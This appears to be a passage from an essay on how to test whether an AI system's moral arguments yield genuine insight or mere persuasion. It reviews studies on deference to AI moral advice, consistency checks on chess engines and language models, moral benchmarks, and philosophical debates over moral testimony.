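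One can object that this argument is still circular. A defender of slavery could deny that enslaved people's testimony deserved equal weight, so anyone who says that hearing them removes a bias has already taken a side. The objection has some force, but the premise that their testimony deserved equal weight assumes much less than "slavery is wrong", and people did not need modern values to accept it. Courts had long recognised that nobody should be the judge in their own case, and slaveholders would have insisted on that rule in a dispute with one another.

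Unlike a test of agreement with present opinion, Anderson's test can count against a view that nearly everyone now holds. It would do so if people had come to hold the view through propaganda or by silencing those it harmed.

Experience can push people in either direction, however. McGrath thinks American opinion of same-sex couples changed quickly in the 1990s partly because public figures whom people already loved came out as gay. People concluded that being gay could not be so bad if someone so admirable was gay. She points out that the same reasoning obstructs reformers. When respected people take part in a practice, others see this as evidence that it is acceptable, and in the 18th century some of the most respected people in Britain and America owned slaves.

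The test is hardest to apply to some of today's most disputed moral ideas, including those about animals and future people. Formerly enslaved people could say what was wrong with the terms of their labour and walk off the estates. Animals can show distress but cannot help interpret an experiment, and people who will live centuries from now cannot take part at all.

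## How could a claim of moral insight be tested?

If an AI system's argument persuades some readers to accept a moral principle that almost nobody holds, they may have learned something, or fluent writing may have misled them. Schut and colleagues tested whether grandmasters had learned from AlphaZero by giving them new puzzles to solve unaided, and researchers could try something similar with ethicists.

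### The grandmaster experiment with moral cases

Take an invented principle: making someone depend on you creates a stronger duty towards them than harming them does. It has some odd consequences. A charity that has run a village clinic for ten years might have to keep it open, even if the same money would save twice as many lives elsewhere. A family that has fed a stray cat for years would owe it more than a driver owes a cat he has injured. The experiment could go like this:

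1. The system records the verdict its principle gives on each of 24 cases, and the researchers keep the verdicts sealed.
2. The researchers split the cases at random, and ethicists from rival schools judge 12 of them unaided.
3. The ethicists study the system's reasoning about those 12 cases.
4. A few weeks later they judge the other 12 cases without access to the system.
5. The researchers count how often the ethicists' verdicts matched the system's, before and after.

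Suppose the matches rise from 25% to 47%, as they did for the grandmasters. In chess, the researchers had good grounds for counting a match with AlphaZero as a correct answer, because AlphaZero had a record of winning games. The moral system has no such record, so a rise in matches would show only that the ethicists agree with it more often, which would also happen if it had misled them.

The experiment can still measure whether the ethicists understood the principle. For each new case, the researchers can ask each ethicist what the principle implies and, separately, what they think themselves. The sealed verdicts are a reasonable answer key for the first question if the principle is clear enough to give definite verdicts. A Kantian can correctly work out what utilitarianism implies without accepting any of it. Only the second question bears on whether the principle is an insight, and it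 has no answer key.

### Learning or persuasion?

People can change their moral judgements without learning anything from the reasons they read. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) asked British adults about everyday dilemmas before and after they saw advice from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. In one dilemma, someone has promised to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200 and then finds an online buyer who will pay $300.

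In the main experiment, with 663 people, the advice always favoured the selfish option. One group read sensible reasons for it, a second read a bare recommendation followed by a neutral retelling of the dilemma, and a third read absurd reasons, such as that laptops may become sentient and feel underappreciated if sold too cheaply.

The sensible reasons persuaded people no more than the bare recommendation did. The recommendation alone moved answers about 7 points towards the selfish option on a 100-point scale, and the absurd reasons moved them about 7 points the other way. Participants seem to have checked the advice for obvious nonsense and otherwise gone along with it.

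The adviser's record made no difference either. In an earlier experiment, one version of the system gave useless advice, such as telling a participant with lazy teammates to try daily interpretive dance and buy three kinds of potted plant. Its later advice on the dilemmas was as persuasive as that of a version that had been helpful throughout.

These were members of the public answering quick questions about small matters, and ethicists with a week to think might weigh the reasons more carefully. But the results suggest that the moral experiment needs two comparison groups. One should see the system's verdicts without its reasoning. If the ethicists in this group change their views as much as those who studied the reasoning, then the reasoning probably taught the latter little.

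The second group should read an equally polished argument, by the same system, for the opposite principle. Suppose 12 of 20 ethicists accept the principle about dependence. If 11 of another 20 accept its opposite, the system is just good at persuading people. If only 3 do, the first principle is easier to defend, perhaps because it is true or because it fits what ethicists already believed. Prior belief is a less plausible explanation if most of them rejected the principle at first, so the comparison is most informative for unpopular ideas, which this kind of test is meant for.

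### Considerations that people keep

An argument can also draw attention to something people had overlooked. The system might point out that the village stopped training its own midwives once the clinic opened, so closing the clinic would leave people worse off than if it had never existed. An ethicist can confirm that this is part of the case and then decide whether it matters.

Researchers can test whether a participant still depends on the system's argument by discrediting it. They could show her a strong rebuttal, or reveal that the system argued just as well for the other side, and then give her new cases. If she drops the system's principle but still asks what people gave up because they relied on someone, she has gained a consideration that she can defend without the system's help.

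Waiting a few weeks is a weaker test, because the effects of persuasion can last too. Landes and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which short conversations with ChatGPT reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, with no significant change in the effect two months later. A false belief produced by persuasion might last just as long. Someone who still holds a consideration when the argument is no longer in front of them has made it their own, but they could still be wrong about its importance.

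Current systems may be able to supply considerations of this kind. For *MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025), philosophers listed the points that a good analysis of each of 1,000 dilemmas should cover. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) gave AI models the same task. On a sample of 100 dilemmas, lists by three leading models covered 84% to 89% of the philosophers' points.

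The models also raised points that the philosophers did not. Across 11 models and another 100 dilemmas, Zhu and Lazar counted 5,748 points that appeared only in a model's list and 2,542 that appeared only in a philosopher's. Some of the models' points concerned things the philosophers rarely mentioned, such as humiliation or shame, which came up 47 times in the models' additions and 4 times in the philosophers'.

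These figures need some caution, partly because other AI models did the counting. About 45% of the models' additions concerned practical wisdom or framing, including advice to present both sides fairly, which is sensible but not really a new moral consideration. Small, weak models covered 81% to 86% of the philosophers' points, so the task doesn't separate strong reasoners from weak ones well. A better test would be to show the philosophers the models' additions, ask which ones they wish they had included, and then check whether they use those in later cases.

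### Agreement among people who began apart

If ten utilitarians accept a new principle, it may simply suit utilitarians. It would be more impressive if both utilitarians and Kantians accepted it, because they would look for different faults. A utilitarian will ask how many lives the charity loses by keeping the clinic open, while a Kantian will ask whether the charity ever promised to stay.

The ethicists should study the argument separately, so that they don't influence each other. The researchers should ask for their reasons as well as their verdicts, because two people can both want to keep the clinic open while one is thinking of the midwives and the other of the charity's reputation. Even then, everyone has read the same system's prose. If its style persuades a third of any audience, some utilitarians and some Kantians will agree because of the style rather than the argument. The group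 that read the opposite argument helps here too, because it shows how much agreement the style produces by itself.

### Checking a judge without an answer key

Researchers could also measure whether the ethicists' judgements became more consistent. This borrows from a method for finding errors in systems that may know more than their examiners. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, gave an early demonstration. Their general form for a check is

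P(x₁, x₂, …) ⇒ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …)

Here f is the judge, and x₁, x₂, … are the questions. P is a relation that people can verify between the questions, and Q is a relation that the correct answers must satisfy if P holds. For example, a forecaster who gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup must give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. If the answers violate Q, at least one of them is wrong, but the check can't show which.

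The main demonstration used Leela Chess Zero, a free chess engine modelled on AlphaZero that rates positions from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. A position with no pawns and no castling is worth the same if the board is rotated or reflected. Swapping both the colours and whose turn it is should also change nothing. Playing the only legal move can't change the expected result, and playing the move the engine considers best shouldn't either. The table shows how often Leela's ratings changed anyway.

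| Change to the position | Positions tested | Rating changed by more than 0.25 | Rating changed by more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating or reflecting the board | 200,000 | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Playing Leela's recommended move | 400,000 | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Playing the only legal move | 400,000 | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Swapping the colours | 400,000 | 0.01% | Under 0.01% |

The failures were rare but sometimes large. In a position from a master-level game, Leela estimated Black's chance of winning at 68% and recommended a rook move that allowed White to force checkmate. After the move, its estimate fell to 0%. Eight times as much search reduced Leela's failures only three- to sevenfold. A program that searched for bad cases found up to nine times as many serious ones as random sampling did. Stockfish also failed some checks. A beginner who would lose every game to these engines can still see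 that at least one of two contradictory ratings must be wrong.

The same paper includes a case closer to ethics. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, whether to grant bail to 1,560 defendants, then asked again with the criminal records made better or worse. For 78 defendants (5%), the model refused bail but granted it when the record was worse. We can tell that something has gone wrong without knowing who deserved bail.

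A failed check therefore counts against a judge, or at least against one of the two verdicts. Passing is much weaker evidence in the judge's favour. An engine that rated every position a draw would pass all the chess checks. Fluri and colleagues also warn that a future model shouldn't be trusted absolutely just because it passes simple checks.

### Is a consistent judge a better one?

Forecasting is a good place to study such tests, because the outcomes eventually become known. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) scored AI forecasters by the profit a bettor could guarantee by exploiting contradictions in their forecasts. If a forecaster gives both the Democrats and the Republicans a 60% chance of winning the same election, someone can bet against both at those odds and profit whoever wins.

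The more consistent forecasters also tended to be more accurate. On some checks the correlation was above 0.9, although other checks showed little. The team then built a forecaster that adjusted each answer to fit its answers to related questions. This made it more consistent on the checks it had been adjusted for, but not on others, and no more accurate.

Inconsistency can be a sign of bad judgement, but removing it doesn't necessarily improve the judgement. An ethicist who becomes more consistent after studying the system's reasoning has resolved at least one contradiction, but may have done so by giving up the correct belief, just as a slaveholder could become more consistent by deciding that enslaved people don't count.

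Researchers have begun to build consistency checks for values. Lazar's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* describes a project in which a team wrote 100 "ladders" of seven statements, each step clearly better or worse than the last. A ladder might describe saving ten lives, then twenty, and so on. The team had AI models choose between each step and 30 unrelated alternatives, 20 times each. The models should choose a step over any given alternative more often as the number of lives saved rises. The best models scored between 70% and 80%, compared with 10% for a model trained only to predict text. Yet when the team checked the order of the steps directly, the models agreed with it about 97% of the time.

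This works because hardly anyone disputes that saving twenty lives is better than saving ten. Most interesting moral questions have no such agreed ranking of answers. *Incoherent by Design* (Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum, 2026) gave three small models what it calls morally equivalent versions of a dilemma and looked for contradictions between the answers. The highest contradiction rate it reports, 78%, comes from 7 of 9 pairs of answers about whether to lie to a mother with dementia.

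However, some of the versions are not equivalent. In one version of a dilemma about library funding, the argument is that rural branches serve people with no alternative and that this benefit outweighs convenience for city dwellers. In another, the argument is that sharing the money evenly would reduce total library use. A good utilitarian might well answer these two versions differently.

The rules of chess settle which positions are equivalent, but people who disagree about a moral principle often disagree about which cases are equivalent. A follower of Peter Singer would call it inconsistent to help a dying child nearby but not one far away, while others think distance matters. To keep such disputes out of the experiment, the ethicists would have to agree on the checks before they saw the system's principle. They could agree only on fairly uncontroversial checks, which would catch crude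 errors more reliably than subtle ones.

### Why high ratings are not enough

People already rate AI moral advice highly. Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025), in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, compared advice from GPT-4o with that of Kwame Anthony Appiah, the philosopher who writes *The Ethicist* column in the New York Times. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 participants rated the model's advice on 50 dilemmas as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, with no significant difference in nuance.

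The writing may explain part of the appeal. In an earlier study, *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) asked 299 American adults to rate moral evaluations without knowing that GPT-4 had written some of them. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, a reply to that study, argues that the model's style explains its high ratings, and notes that the human answers came from undergraduates. This objection is weaker when the comparison is with Appiah, a professional writer.

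Even with style held constant, though, raters tend to credit advisers who agree with them, as McGrath pointed out. In one experiment by Landes and colleagues, participants rated the quality of GPT-4o's advice 79 out of 100 on average when it recommended the generous option and 39 when it recommended the selfish one. They may have been right to prefer the generous advice, but the scores mostly reflect which conclusion they liked. A system that told people something true but unwelcome would probably get a low score, as AlphaGo would have if the commentators had rated move 37 when it was played.

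Other tests compare a model's moral reactions with people's. Hubbard, Kidd and Stupu, in *Crocodile Tears*, a working paper from Harvard's Allen Lab for Democracy Renovation, gave four models three kinds of choice:

- A taboo trade-off sets a sacred value against an ordinary one, such as workers' safety against profit.
- A routine trade-off involves only ordinary values, such as higher pay or a shorter commute.
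- A tragic trade-off sets two sacred values against each other, such as workers' safety against preventing pollution.

People usually find tragic choices, which are between two sacred values, the hardest. The models rated them much harder than the taboo choices, which shows some sensitivity to what was at stake, but no harder than the routine ones. They also made the tragic choices with more certainty than people do. The models differed a great deal. GPT-4o showed the human pattern in 13 of 15 runs, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in only one. Both models have since been superseded.

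Hubbard and colleagues think the gap between how difficult the models said a choice was and how decisively they made it undermines trust in them. Ethicists should be careful about treating a system's account of its deliberation as the real basis for its verdicts when that account doesn't match its choices. But the study uses human reactions as its standard. A judge with more moral insight than people might find some tragic choices easy, and this test would count that as a fault.

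### Who writes the answer key?

Most tests of models' moral judgement compare it with a reference standard. *Beyond Verdicts*, a paper by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar for the AI conference AAAI, surveyed 69 evaluations published between 2020 and 2025 and found that 52 (75%) did this. The reference was often the judgement of paid online workers or experts.

Any system scored this way loses marks for disagreeing with the people who wrote the answer key. MedEthEx, an early program described in *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*, learned from the verdicts of a single medical ethicist and could not learn from two who disagreed. At best it would predict what that ethicist would say, so it could never show that she was wrong.

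Other fields have faulty answer keys too, but people can correct them. LaCroix and Luccioni report an average labelling error rate of 3.3% in some of the most widely used AI datasets. Anyone who looks at a photograph of a cat labelled as a dog can see the mistake, but correcting a moral label takes another moral judgement.

MoReBench is meant to avoid the problem by marking the reasoning instead of the final verdict, but its scores still depend heavily on how the criteria are worded. Zhu and Lazar used AI models to find criteria that were too narrow by the benchmark's own standards, and rewrote 44% of them. The average score of 13 models rose from 71% to 89%, although their answers had not changed.

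Snoswell and colleagues would rather ask whether a system is reasonable. On their account, a reasonable agent reaches verdicts within an acceptable range, gives adequate reasons for them, treats similar cases alike, and makes understandable mistakes. This is a sensible standard for an assistant that has to serve people who disagree, but it would be a poor way to find moral insight, because the views in question are far outside the acceptable range.

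Their survey also found that none of the 69 papers had investigated whether a model's stated reasons led to its verdict. This is less of a problem for the ethicists' experiment, since they can judge an argument on its merits regardless of its source. It matters much more if people want to rely on the system when they can't follow the argument.

### Is the idea new?

Unlike AlphaZero, which trained without human games, language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, including philosophy, scripture, novels and arguments on the internet. As a result, a model may imitate moral reasoning without understanding it, which Haas, Bridgers and colleagues (2026) call the facsimile problem in *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*.

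Novelty is also harder to check for a moral idea than for a chess position. A position has either occurred in a recorded game or not, but a principle can be worded in many ways and take weaker or stronger forms. The invented principle about dependence clearly resembles one in Antoine de Saint-Exupéry's children's book *The Little Prince* (1943), in which a fox teaches the prince that he is responsible for ever for what he has tamed. The fox doesn't compare this duty with the duty to repair harm, so a defender could say that the invented principle goes further. Whether that makes it new depends on how finely one distinguishes between ideas, as it did with move 37.

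A forgotten idea can still be an insight to the people who hear it, just as the Berlin defence was old when Kramnik made it fashionable. But a language model can't earn trust as AlphaGo Zero did, by reaching familiar conclusions on its own. A model that condemns slavery was trained on text by thousands of people who condemn it, so its agreement with us is little guide to how it would judge a question that people have got wrong. Agreement between several language models is also weak evidence, because they learn from much of the same text.

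Researchers could in principle train a model only on writing from before 1700 and see whether it condemned slavery more firmly than most writers of the time did. If it did, that would suggest that such a system can improve on the moral views in its training text. But slavery already had critics, whom the model might simply repeat, and there is far less text from that period to learn from. The researchers would also know which answer they hoped for and could adjust the training until they got it.

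### Understanding and taking someone's word

Suppose a system is reliable about morality. The philosopher Alison Hills argues in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009) that relying on its word would still leave out something important. She imagines Eleanor, who has always enjoyed eating meat, and a trustworthy friend who tells her that it is wrong. Eleanor believes her friend and doesn't look into the reasons. She may now know that eating meat is wrong, but she doesn't understand why.

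According to Hills, someone who understands why something is wrong can follow an explanation, give one in her own words, and draw the right conclusion in a similar case from similar reasons. Eleanor can't work out whether her friend's verdict extends to oysters, or explain to her family why she no longer eats lamb. Like McGrath, Hills adds that someone who merely defers isn't acting for the right reasons.

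A transfer test measures something close to the ability to handle similar cases. An ethicist who can apply the principle about dependence to 12 new cases and explain each verdict has done much of what Hills asks. But nobody can understand why something is wrong if it isn't wrong. If the principle is false, the ethicist has only become skilled at applying a mistake, and could still pass the test.

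Other philosophers defend taking moral advice on trust. Paulina Sliwa, in *In Defense of Moral Testimony* (2012), points out that people often ask their friends what they ought to do, and that this can be sensible when they know anger or self-interest is clouding their judgement. David Enoch, in *A Defense of Moral Deference* (2014), emphasises the risk to other people. If Ann, who is right 70% of the time, follows her own judgement instead of that of the adviser who is right 95% of the time, she makes 25 more mistakes in every 100 decisions. Her wish to understand is a poor excuse for mistakes that harm other people.

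Hills and her critics are partly talking about different things. Enoch is right that someone who must decide today should usually follow the more reliable judge, but Hills is right that Ann also has reason to find out why the adviser disagrees with her, especially if she will face similar decisions again. Ann can act on the advice now and work through the reasons later.

Enoch's argument works only if Ann has good evidence that her adviser is more reliable than she is, which brings back the credentials problem. A woman who knows that grief is affecting her judgement can sensibly defer to a hospital ethicist whose advice on ordinary cases she and others have judged sound. It is much harder to justify deferring to an AI system when it recommends something that she and the ethicist both find absurd.
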